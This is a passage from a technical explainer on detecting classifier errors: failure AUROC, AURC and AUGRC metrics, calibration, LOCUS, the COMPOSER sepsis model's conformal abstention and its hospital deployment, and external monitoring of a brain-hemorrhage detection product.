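Failure AUROC pairs every wrong prediction with every correct one and gives the share of pairs in which the correct prediction ranks higher. Three wrong and seven correct predictions make 21 pairs. The wrong predictions have four, five and five correct ones above them in A's list, and zero, seven and seven in B's, for a total of 14 in each list. Both systems therefore have a failure AUROC of 14/21, or 0.67, although B's AURC is almost twice A's.

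### One benchmark for four research fields

Jaeger and colleagues compared four fields: misclassification detection, selective classification, uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection. Tests of out-of-distribution detection usually measure whether a score separates familiar inputs from foreign ones, regardless of whether the classifier labels them correctly. These tests therefore count a detector as correct when it flags an unusual picture that the classifier labels correctly, or passes a familiar picture that the classifier labels wrongly. Jaeger and colleagues argue that if the purpose is to catch a classifier's errors, the test should count those errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the standard detectors do not properly address even whether an input is out of distribution.

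The benchmark, FD-Shifts, used six image collections: wildlife photographs, tissue slides, house numbers, a set of object categories called BREEDS, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each, the researchers tested the scores on images like the training data and on one or more kinds of shift. In a sub-class shift, one of the labels is still right, but the image shows a kind of example missing from the training data, such as a new breed of ape. Corruption shifts degrade the images in 15 ways at five strengths. In a new-class shift, none of the labels fit the image, as when a classifier for apes and bears receives a meerkat or a house number.

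The baseline score was the highest softmax probability. A network first produces a raw score, or logit, for each category, and softmax converts these into probabilities that sum to 1:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly (50 times here) with random parts switched off and averages the results. ConfidNet trains an extra component to estimate the probability of the true category. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier to hold back part of a bet when unsure, and uses the amount held back as a warning. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for a small convolutional network.

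| Test images | Plain softmax | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, familiar | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 |
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Wildlife, familiar | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 |
| Wildlife, sub-class shift | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 |
| BREEDS, sub-class shift | 175 | 173 | 176 | 185 |
| Tissue slides, familiar | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 |
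| Tissue slides, another hospital | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 |

ConfidNet beat the softmax baseline on both sets of tissue slides, but its AURC on wildlife images was more than twice the baseline's. Deep Gamblers had the best result on the familiar slides but did much worse on slides from another hospital. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures.

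The benchmark also included the Mahalanobis distance, which had performed poorly in Gao's gene experiments. Here it was computed from the internal representations of a vision transformer, a larger network pretrained on many more images. Its AURC was worse than softmax's on familiar wildlife images (188 against 86) and on slides from another hospital (95 against 63), but better on some new-class shifts, such as CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with house numbers (49 against 53). The benchmark did not include the trust score.

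Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC because some warning methods change the classifier as well as the ranking. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better failure AUROC than softmax with dropout, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. Failure AUROC doesn't reward a method for preventing errors, whereas AURC reflects both accuracy and ranking. Dropout had the better AURC on both datasets.

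They also found that rounding can lower the softmax baseline's score. When one logit is far above the others, a computer may store the probability as exactly 1, so all such predictions tie. With the transformer on CIFAR-10, the failure AUROC of softmax was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers. A new method that appears to beat softmax by a few points may do so only because the softmax probabilities were badly rounded.

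### Confident errors and the AUGRC

Two years later, Jaeger co-wrote a paper showing that AURC, the metric he had recommended, gives too much weight to a few very confident errors (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). In the ten-prediction example, moving an error from first to second place lowers the AURC by 0.100, while moving one from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011.

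Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the weight of an error for large samples. It is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions whose confidence is no higher than the error's. An error in the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. The weight grows without limit as G approaches 1.

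As a result, a worse ranking can get a better AURC. Suppose a third system, C, puts the three errors in fourth, sixth and eighth place. Its failure AUROC is 0.57, below B's 0.67, yet its AURC is 0.208, much better than B's 0.324. Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10, where Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better ranking than a dropout-based score but a worse AURC. Only four of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors caused the early peaks in its risk–coverage curve. Its most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so mistakes in the data were partly responsible for its worse AURC.

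Their remedy is to divide the number of accepted errors by all cases instead of by the accepted ones. They call the result generalized risk, and it equals selective risk times coverage. At 10% coverage, B has accepted one wrong prediction out of ten, so its generalized risk is 0.10, although its selective risk is 1.00. The area under this new curve, the AUGRC, depends only on accuracy (acc) and failure AUROC:

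AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Suppose two cases are drawn at random and the confidence of the second sets the threshold. The AUGRC is the probability that the first case is wrong and the system still accepts it. The formula's first term covers pairs in which the second case is right but has lower confidence. The second term covers pairs in which both cases are wrong and the first has higher confidence, which is true half the time when both are wrong. The formula gives 0.115 for A and B and 0.135 for C, so the order now agrees with failure AUROC.

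The formula also allows comparisons between different models:

- Accuracy 0.90, failure AUROC 0.80: 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10² = 0.018 + 0.005 = 0.023
- Accuracy 0.95, failure AUROC 0.60: 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.05 + ½ × 0.05² = 0.019 + 0.001 = 0.020

The more accurate model has the lower (better) AUGRC even though its warning is only a little better than guessing, because it makes half as many errors. A low AUGRC is therefore evidence of a good system, but not necessarily of a good warning. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that when accuracy is fixed, AUGRC ranks warnings exactly as failure AUROC does, so it doesn't provide an independent check on that ranking.

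*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) doesn't treat AURC's weighting as a flaw. It keeps a version of AURC because confident errors are the ones that remain after a system rejects everything doubtful. A security team that acts automatically on only the most confident tenth of its alerts has good reason to care about errors among them. But that team knows roughly what coverage it wants, so it would learn more from the selective risk at that coverage than from an average over all thresholds. In the malware tests, the two metrics mostly agreed anyway, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

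Both areas, as researchers usually compute them, also treat all errors alike. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even though one makes more serious errors, and that a metric that weights errors by severity can reverse the AURC ranking. For example, two systems may each accept one wrong scan result, but one result is a harmless false alarm and the other is a missed tumour. The AUGRC can account for such differences if someone specifies the loss for each kind of error.

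### What later tests found

Traub and colleagues reran the FD-Shifts comparison with 13 scores. Switching the metric from AURC to AUGRC changed which three ranked highest on familiar images in five of the six collections. Small differences between leading methods therefore deserve little weight, but this result does not strengthen the case for the elaborate ones.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used both metrics and grouped scores whose results were statistically indistinguishable. Simple scores based on the output probabilities still did best at finding misclassifications, for convolutional networks and transformers alike. For foreign images, the best choice depended on the network and on how foreign the images were. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin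 between categories did best on images close to the training data, and geometric scores became more competitive as the images became less like it. They could predict a shortlist of suitable detectors from the geometry of a trained network's representations, without using any foreign images.

Hospital data support the same baseline, although it performs far less well on them. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers reported were false. The researchers tried to identify the false findings from the classifier's margin, meaning how far its output lay from the decision threshold, and from saliency maps, which highlight the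 parts of an image that influenced the output. They scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest.

The margin had a failure AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69 on the reported findings. The map score was close to chance in most tests, with a best result of 0.62 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Adding the map score to a detector fitted at the training hospital raised the failure AUROC by at most 0.011, and it made the convolutional network's detector worse in Hanoi. Errors were slightly more common with more concentrated maps at the training hospital, but less common with them in Hanoi. An explanation that looks anatomically sensible is therefore poor evidence that the finding is real.

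Other information can still improve on the output probability. In the earlier comparison by Xiong and colleagues, a method that combined the probability with information about neighbouring records usually did better. Anyone who proposes a new score should at least show that it beats a correctly computed softmax probability on several data sets, including shifted ones.

### Why calibration does not fix a ranking

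Practitioners often calibrate an overconfident model's probabilities. This helps a user who applies Chow's rule, but it may not improve how well the model's confidence scores rank its predictions.

Two models can both be perfectly calibrated and right 90% of the time, yet have different failure AUROCs. If one model gives every prediction 90% confidence, its failure AUROC is 0.50 because all its predictions tie. If the other gives 80% of its predictions 100% confidence and the remaining 20% of them 50% confidence, all its errors are in the less confident group, and its failure AUROC is 0.94.

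Recalibration usually raises or lowers all scores without changing their order. For example, scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 might become 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. A system that accepts the highest-scoring half of its predictions therefore accepts the same ones as before and makes the same errors.

Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a partial exception. It divides all logits by a constant T before applying softmax, which can change how predictions rank by confidence when there are more than two categories. Suppose one prediction has a single serious rival category, 1.2 below the top logit, and another has three, each 2.5 below. Their top probabilities are 0.77 and 0.80. With T = 2, these become 0.65 and 0.54, so the first prediction now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that such changes do little for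 selective prediction. They also warn against histogram binning, which creates ties by replacing all scores in an interval with one value.

Their paper compares each system with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is a, the ideal system has 100% accuracy up to coverage a, and accuracy a/c at any higher coverage c. The selective classification gap is the ideal system's accuracy minus the tested system's accuracy at the same coverage. In the ten-prediction example, an ideal system would accept seven correct predictions at 70% coverage. System A accepts five correct and two wrong ones, so its accuracy is 71% and the gap is 29 percentage points.

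Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources:

- **Bayes noise:** the input does not settle the outcome, as when two defendants with identical records behave differently.
- **Approximation error:** the model is worse than the best possible rule for these inputs.
- **Ranking error:** the score puts less reliable predictions ahead of more reliable ones.
- **Statistical noise:** results vary by chance in a finite sample. This term shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many cases.
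- **Optimisation error and shift:** training stopped short of the best available model, or the new cases differ from the old ones.

The list is more useful for diagnosing the gap than for accounting for it exactly. Rabanser and Papernot present the sum of the terms as an upper limit on the gap, but their formula sets approximation error to zero whenever a two-category model answers "1", even if that answer is nearly always wrong. For example, if every case has a 10% chance of being a 1 and the model always answers "1", the gap at 10% coverage is 90 points. Bayes noise contributes only 10 of those points, and the approximation and ranking terms contribute nothing.

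Their experiments on CIFAR-100 support the practical point. Temperature scaling improved calibration for three networks but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. Some of that reduction may have come from better predictions, because their measure of the total gap, AURC minus its ideal value, still depends on accuracy.

Moving a model to a new site can also make its scores poorly calibrated while leaving its ranking mostly intact. In the chest X-ray study, Chapagai and colleagues tested the models at Stanford with the decision thresholds from the training hospital. The convolutional network still ranked X-rays well at Stanford, with an AUROC above 0.82 for detecting edema, but it reported under 1% of edema cases, down from 42%.

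Labelled examples from the setting where a model is used can fix its calibration even when the model has almost no skill. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) calibrated detectors of faked faces on labelled examples from each image generator. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was at most 0.06 in all 61 tests, including some in which the detector did no better than chance. Without labelled examples from a new generator, calibration carried over from familiar ones worsened almost exactly in proportion to the detector's loss of skill.

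### Flagging by expected loss

Scoring predictions as right or wrong is too coarse for a model that predicts prices or doses, because a small error may be harmless and a large one serious. *Locus* (Barreto, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) flags predictions by how large their error is likely to be. The method works with any existing model and needs cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on. The user chooses a tolerable error τ and a risk level α, such as 10%.

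LOCUS first splits these cases in two. It trains a second model on one half to predict the distribution of the first model's errors for any given input, then checks the predicted distributions on the other half. If they are accurate, 90% of the actual errors will fall below the predicted 90th percentile. If the second model underestimates the errors, it might take the predicted 96th percentile to cover 90% of them, and LOCUS would then use the 96th percentile for every new case. The result, U(x), is an upper estimate of the error for input x, in the same units as the prediction. LOCUS flags the prediction if U(x) exceeds the threshold τ.

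Barreto and colleagues illustrate this with house prices and an error tolerance of $70,000. The model predicted about $338,000 for a house that sold for $150,000. A standard estimate of how much prices vary among such houses was only $17,000, which would have caused little concern. LOCUS gave an upper estimate of $189,000 for the error and flagged the prediction. A detector of unusual cases flagged another house, but LOCUS gave an upper estimate of $68,000 for the error and accepted the prediction, which was off by only $3,000.

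The guarantee means that, over many new cases, at most a share α (here 10%) should have an error above τ and still go unflagged. An unflagged case has U(x) ≤ τ, so if its error is above τ, it is also above U(x). The calibration step ensures that the error exceeds U(x) in at most 10% of cases.

This limits generalized risk but not selective risk. Out of 1,000 houses, the guarantee allows about 100 accepted predictions with intolerable errors. If LOCUS accepts 900 predictions, that is 11% of them, but if it accepts only 200, it could be half. Barreto and colleagues expect the rate among accepted cases to be close to α when the second model is good, and the rate was close to α on nearly all of their 13 data sets. A user who needs a firm limit on that rate can choose the threshold with more labelled data. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) do this for a system that identifies molecules in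 *When should we trust the annotation?*, selecting a threshold that keeps the selective risk below a target with a stated probability. Both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, so neither covers a move to a new city or laboratory.

To compare rankings, Barreto and colleagues set the tolerance so that about 30% of errors exceeded it, and had each method accept about 70% of cases. If cases were accepted at random, about 30% of them would have large errors. On the house prices, LOCUS reduced this to about 19%, compared with 27% for a score based on price variation. The detector of unusual cases left 35%, worse than random. On a data set called "star", all the methods stayed near 29%, so modelling the loss does not help if the inputs contain no information about it.

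### When the model improves but the warning does not

A user who receives a flag wants to know how likely the output is to be wrong. None of the metrics above gives that probability, because it also depends on how common errors are. For example, a warning might flag 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones for each of two models that produce 1,000 outputs each.

| | 5% errors | 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
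| Wrong outputs flagged | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 95 of 950 | 99 of 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40/135 = 30% | 8/107 = 7% |
| Errors among unflagged outputs | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | 2 of 893 (0.2%) |

Suppose a warning flags 80% of a model's wrong outputs and 10% of its correct ones. If the model's error rate is e, the share of flagged outputs that are actually wrong is 0.8e / (0.8e + 0.1(1 − e)). This share falls as the model improves, even if the warning still flags the same percentages of wrong and correct outputs. At a 5% error rate, the share is about 30%. To keep it at 30% for a model with a 1% error rate, the warning would have to flag only about 2% of correct outputs instead of 10%.

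Image classifiers have become more accurate while their failure AUROC has stayed roughly the same. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, replacing a small network with a transformer cut the error rate from 5.7% to 1.2%, but the failure AUROC of softmax rose only from 0.937 to 0.949.

The better model is still safer, since fewer errors go undetected. But people who check its flags find 12 false alarms for every real error, compared with 2 or 3 for the worse model. Neither failure AUROC nor AUGRC reflects this, because the AUROC of the flag in the table is 0.85 for both models and the AUGRC improves from 0.008 to 0.002. If a check costs a fifth as much as an error, checking is worthwhile only when more than 20% of flags are right. Checking would therefore save money for the model with 5% errors but waste it for the model with 1%, unless the designer raised the threshold.

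## A sepsis model that declines unfamiliar patients

False alarms are a serious problem in predicting sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Treatment works better the earlier it starts, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. But only about 3 or 4 of every 100 patient-hours in intensive care fall in the period before sepsis begins, so a model that checks every patient every hour has many chances to raise a false alarm.

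*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego that aims to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it. It uses 40 routine variables, such as heart rate, temperature, white-cell count and age. If a patient's record for a given hour is too unlike the cases the model handled well, COMPOSER marks that hour "indeterminate" and gives no risk score.

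A record can look unfamiliar because the patient is unusual, someone entered a wrong value, or the hospital orders tests on a different schedule. Missing tests are a particular danger because COMPOSER fills each gap with the last known value or, if there is none, the average. A patient with few tests can therefore look average and get a reassuringly low score.

### Conformal prediction

COMPOSER uses conformal prediction, a way of testing whether a new case fits in with a set of known ones, to determine which hours to decline. The test requires a nonconformity score, which can be any formula that gives stranger cases higher numbers. Suppose a clinic has the temperatures of 19 healthy adults, and the score is the distance between one person's temperature and the average of everyone else's. If a 20th healthy adult from the same population arrives, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the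 highest score, ignoring ties. A clinic that turns away newcomers only when they have the highest score will therefore turn away 5% of healthy adults.

This argument uses only ranks, so it works for any score and any distribution of temperatures. It does require that the order in which the 20 people arrived makes no difference, which statisticians call exchangeability. It limits the share of familiar cases that the test rejects, but the share of unfamiliar cases that the test catches depends on the score. If the clinic used shoe size instead of temperature, it would still turn away 5% of healthy adults, but it would catch only about 5% of people with a fever.

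The p-value expresses the rank as the share of cases, including the new one, that are at least as strange as the new one. To classify a case, the method compares it with known cases of each label and keeps every label whose p-value exceeds a limit such as 0.05. With that limit, the labels it keeps will include the right one at least 95% of the time over many cases. It may keep one label, several if the case is ambiguous, or none if the case resembles no known group.

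### COMPOSER's two reference sets

COMPOSER declines to make a prediction only when a case fits neither of its two groups, septic and non-septic. Before this test, it reduces the influence of old measurements. It multiplies each standardised measurement by a weight that depends on δ, the hours since staff took it, and on α, a number that the network learns for each variable:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1/(1 + exp(−α²δ/24)))

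With α = 1, a new measurement has a weight of 1, a day-old one 0.54 and a two-day-old one 0.24. Standardised values average 0, so this weighting pulls old measurements towards the average. A small neural network, the encoder, then compresses the record into a list of 40 numbers, H.

COMPOSER compares H with a set of septic patient-hours and a set of non-septic ones, both from the training data. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The nonconformity score η is minus the sum of these similarities:

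η = −Σ cos(H, Hⱼ)

A typical case's score is large and negative, and a strange one's is closer to zero or positive. The cosine ignores length, so an arrow ten times as long as the others still scores as typical if it points the same way.

The p-value for each set is the fraction of its reference cases that score at least as high as the new case. If either p-value exceeds 0.05, COMPOSER passes H to a separate network that calculates the risk of sepsis.

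Suppose each set contains 200 cases, and a patient's average similarity to the non-septic cases is 0.40. The patient's score is −200 × 0.40 = −80. If 30 of the 200 reference cases score −80 or higher, p is 30/200 = 0.15, and the patient passes. The table shows this patient (A) and two others.

| Patient | Septic cases at least as strange | p | Non-septic cases at least as strange | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
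| A | 4 | 0.020 | 30 | 0.150 | Risk score |
| B | 11 | 0.055 | 2 | 0.010 | Risk score |
| C | 10 | 0.050 | 7 | 0.035 | Indeterminate |

A new case passes only if at least 11 of the 200 cases in one set are as strange as it is. Patient C just fails, with 10, but would pass under the usual formula, which also counts the new case and gives 11/201 = 0.055. Patient A resembles only the non-septic set but could still get a high risk score, because the p-values determine only whether the second network runs.

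The 0.05 limit would guarantee that COMPOSER declines 5% of familiar patients only if the reference cases were a fair sample of future patients, but Shashikumar and colleagues selected them. They kept training cases with fairly complete data and a fairly accurate risk score, and chose the cut-offs that gave the best F2 score, which weights finding septic cases more heavily than avoiding false alarms. "Unfamiliar" therefore means unlike the cases that the model handled well, a definition that combines the density and local fit principles described earlier. Even in the training hospital's intensive care units, COMPOSER declined about a quarter of non-septic hours.

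Shashikumar and colleagues say the setting gives 95% confidence that an accepted case is not an outlier. However, a p-value above 0.05 means only that there was too little evidence to reject the case. It does not limit how many unfamiliar patients are accepted.

### The 2021 evaluation

The evaluation used records of 515,720 patients from intensive care units and emergency departments at two university hospital systems, UC San Diego and Emory. The researchers trained the model on some of the San Diego patients and tested it on other San Diego patients, later San Diego patients and all the Emory patients. COMPOSER declined to make a prediction for roughly 20% of the non-septic patient-hours and 8% of the septic ones, out of more than six million in total.

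| | Non-septic hours declined | Septic hours declined |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care units | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

It rarely declined every septic hour of the same patient. This happened to a median of 1.1% of septic patients across the test groups.

At Emory's intensive care unit, reported false alarms fell from 0.296 per patient-hour with a baseline network to 0.043 with COMPOSER, a reduction of 85.5%. In a 20-bed unit, that would be a drop from about six false alarms an hour to about one.

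The baseline's reported precision, the share of its alarms that were right, does not fit its other figures. About 300 of every 10,000 hours at this unit were septic. At the researchers' target sensitivity of 80%, the baseline would raise an alarm in 240 of them. At its specificity of 67.0%, it would also raise false alarms in 33% of the other 9,700 hours, or 3,201. Its precision should therefore be 240/3,441, or 7%, but the paper reports 23.0%. Even if the baseline had caught all 300 septic hours, its precision would have been only 8.6%.

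The same calculation gives COMPOSER a precision of 21%, fairly close to the reported 24.3%. The baseline's precision is more likely to be wrong than its specificity, because its false-alarm rate of 0.296 is close to the 0.32 that the specificity implies. In that case, COMPOSER was about three times as precise as the baseline, and the paper understates its advantage. If the specificity is wrong instead, its true value must have been about 92%, and COMPOSER had no advantage in false alarms.

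The researchers also seem to have counted false alarms differently for COMPOSER and the baseline. COMPOSER's specificity of 90.7% implies about 0.09 false alarms per patient-hour, twice the reported 0.043. The protocol silences a model for six hours after each alarm, which could explain the lower number. But under that rule no model could have exceeded about 0.19 on these patients, and the baseline's reported rate was higher than that. Based on specificity alone, COMPOSER raised false alarms in 9.3% of non-septic hours, compared with 33.0% for the baseline, a reduction of 72%.

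It is unclear how much of this reduction came from declining to predict. The baseline was a plain two-layer network, so it also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements. Declining a random quarter of non-septic hours would have removed only a quarter of the false alarms.

The paper's main results appear to leave out the hours COMPOSER declined as indeterminate, since they cover only 4.9 million hours, about 80% of the total. If so, its sensitivity of 78.9% at Emory's intensive care unit applies only to the hours it accepted, and it raised an alarm in just under 70% of all septic hours.

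The researchers also compared COMPOSER with the commercial sepsis alert from Epic, which makes San Diego's record system. In intensive care, COMPOSER had far fewer false alarms per patient-hour (0.029 against 0.132). In the emergency department, where the hospital later installed it, the rates were almost the same (0.047 against 0.050). But COMPOSER's alarms there came earlier, a median of 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

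### Deployment in two emergency departments

UC San Diego began using COMPOSER in two emergency departments on 7 December 2022. The system recalculates each patient's score every hour. If the score is above the threshold, a nurse who opens the patient's chart sees an alert with the main reasons for it. The nurse can reply that there is no suspected infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. Nurses chose the last reply for about 55% of alerts.

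In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch and 1,152 from the 145 days after it. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with an expected 11.4%, or 22 fewer deaths than expected. They estimated the expected rate with a statistical model fitted to the earlier period and adjusted for factors such as season, age and severity of illness.

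More than half of that difference depends on the forecast. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was 0.8 percentage points. The other 1.1 points come from the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise was plausible, since the 145 days included the winter, when sepsis patients do worse. But the forecast's interval was wide, from 9.8% to 13.0%, and about four more deaths would have put the actual result inside it.

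Mortality fell significantly at one of the two sites, a "safety net" hospital, but not at the other, which provides highly specialised care. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients at the specialised hospital may have had other illnesses that limited the benefit of early treatment. They add that staff may have followed the alerts more closely because they knew researchers were watching. The alerts seem to have changed care at both hospitals, where more patients received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments (53.4% overall, against an expected 48.4%).

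The researchers did not randomize patients, and they tested the whole system, including the alerts, staff training and regular feedback to nurses. They did not compare COMPOSER with a version that never declined, so the study cannot show whether declining itself helped. The study also included only patients with sepsis, but declining is mainly meant to prevent false alarms for patients without it. Boussina and colleagues did not measure effects on those patients, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Three of the study's authors are co-founders of Clairyon, a digital health start-up, according to UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026), a news release about their later research.

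### What to do with an indeterminate case

Shashikumar and colleagues write that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. In the emergency departments, only a high score triggered an alert, so a nurse could not tell from the absence of an alert whether the patient had a low score or no score. COMPOSER's developers compare the conformal test in *Making AI Algorithms Safer* to a circuit breaker that cuts the power when someone plugs a 100-volt appliance into a 220-volt socket. A tripped breaker is easier to notice than a missing score, because the appliance stops working.

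The evaluation figures allow a rough estimate of how often indeterminate hours are septic. If 3% of hours in intensive care are septic, and COMPOSER declines 13% of the septic and 26% of the non-septic hours, then out of 10,000 hours it would decline 39 septic and 2,522 non-septic ones, so 1.5% of indeterminate hours would be septic. That is half the overall rate but higher than the roughly 0.9% among low scores at Emory's intensive care unit, and far too low to justify treating every indeterminate patient for sepsis. A sensible response would be to assess the patient as if there were no model, which is also how one should respond to an undercutting defeater.

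Clinicians may not respond this way. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination. The clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with a model's predictions. For a randomly chosen group of clinicians, the system hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the predictions the system was designed to hide, nearly all of which were wrong.

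| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones, even though the clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a hidden prediction could be either positive or negative. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean "no", or that the predictions still on the screen drew their attention away from the hidden ones. The second explanation would not apply to COMPOSER, which predicts only one condition. In an exploratory analysis, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before, but by only 2 among those who had.

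An "indeterminate" label on its own could therefore do harm in sepsis, where a missed case can be fatal. Frequent messages would also be a burden. If COMPOSER declines to make a prediction for a quarter of patient-hours, about five patients in a full 20-bed intensive care unit will be labeled indeterminate at any time.

Shashikumar and colleagues propose grouping these cases by how much data is missing and whether the risk score would have been high or low, and recommending an action for each group. If data is missing, staff could order the tests. If the record is complete but unusual, more tests may not help, and a doctor would have to decide without the model. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) examines a similar choice for clinical language models, which may have to act before all the evidence is available. Shashikumar and colleagues also expect that flagging outliers would help on its own,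 citing an experiment in which such messages helped people correct a model's mistakes.

UC San Diego's *AIVIS* project, which began in 2023, aims to build a system that automatically orders nursing assessments and laboratory tests to reduce the uncertainty of its predictions. The project description includes no results.

Indeterminate cases can also be useful in aggregate. If the share of declined hours at a hospital rises from one month to the next, the hospital's patients or records have probably changed. Engineers can see this rise without waiting to learn which patients had sepsis, and can then check whether the model needs an update.

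### Later versions of COMPOSER

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, a newer version that uses a language model for some uncertain cases. The system sends an alert for any risk score above 0.75. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model first searches the doctors' notes for signs and symptoms. A separate calculator then ranks 19 possible conditions by how well they explain those signs. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspected bacterial infection.

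In these uncertain cases, for example at a score of 0.6, the patient is familiar enough for a prediction but the evidence for sepsis is mixed. Indeterminate patients get no score, so the language model never reads their notes.

The researchers ran the new version on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024 without showing its alerts to staff. Its sensitivity was 70.8%, the same as the original's, and its reported precision was 58.2%, up from 25.1%. Some of this gain comes from uneven scoring. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as a false alarm only if sepsis ranked first. For example, if the system sent alerts for 50 patients with sepsis and 100 without, its true precision would be 50/150, or 33%. If it ranked sepsis first for 40 of the 100, this method would report 50/90, or 56%.

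Two doctors also reviewed the charts of 50 patients with false alarms and agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Alerts for these patients may still have been useful, although both reviewers were authors of the study.

Another follow-up, *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (Gross, Donahue and colleagues, 2025), used COMPOSER scores to divide 34,087 emergency patients into "probable" and "possible" sepsis groups. Among patients with possible sepsis and a low risk of shock, mortality was similar whether they received antibiotics early or late, and the researchers suggest that doctors could take more time to assess them. The study has no third group for indeterminate cases. A hospital that adopted this approach would need a separate rule for patients whose scores COMPOSER withholds, because the lack of a score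 is no reason to delay antibiotics.

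## Monitoring a commercial brain-scan AI from outside

COMPOSER's developers could build a warning into their model because they had its code and training data. A hospital that buys an AI product usually has neither, so any warning must come from something the hospital can run alongside the product.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of this kind, built at Stanford for a product that looks for intracranial hemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) on head CT scans. The product, which the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared, answers yes or no and marks suspicious slices of the scan. The monitor, called the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), runs five other hemorrhage detectors on the same scan. The more of these detectors agree with the product, the more confidence a radiologist should have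 in its answer.

### Why agreement is evidence

Suppose the product reports bleeding, and such reports are right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. A second model, which is right on 90% of scans with bleeding and 90% of scans without, also reports bleeding. This model is nine times as likely to report bleeding when it is present as when it is absent, so its agreement raises the odds to 36 to 1, or 97%. If four more such models agreed, the odds would exceed 200,000 to 1.

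This calculation assumes that the models make errors independently, so when a speck of calcium causes an error in the product, each of the five models still has only a 10% chance of making the same error. If the five were copies of one another, their agreement would provide no more evidence than a single model's output. If they were copies of the product, their agreement would provide no evidence that its output was correct.

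EMM's five submodels are far from independent because they were all trained on the same scans with the same labels. A kind of bleeding that is rare or mislabeled in those scans could cause all five to make the same mistake. The vendor doesn't disclose its training data, so Fang and colleagues don't know whether the commercial product was trained on the same scans. Even models that share nothing in their training can miss the same bleed if it is very faint.

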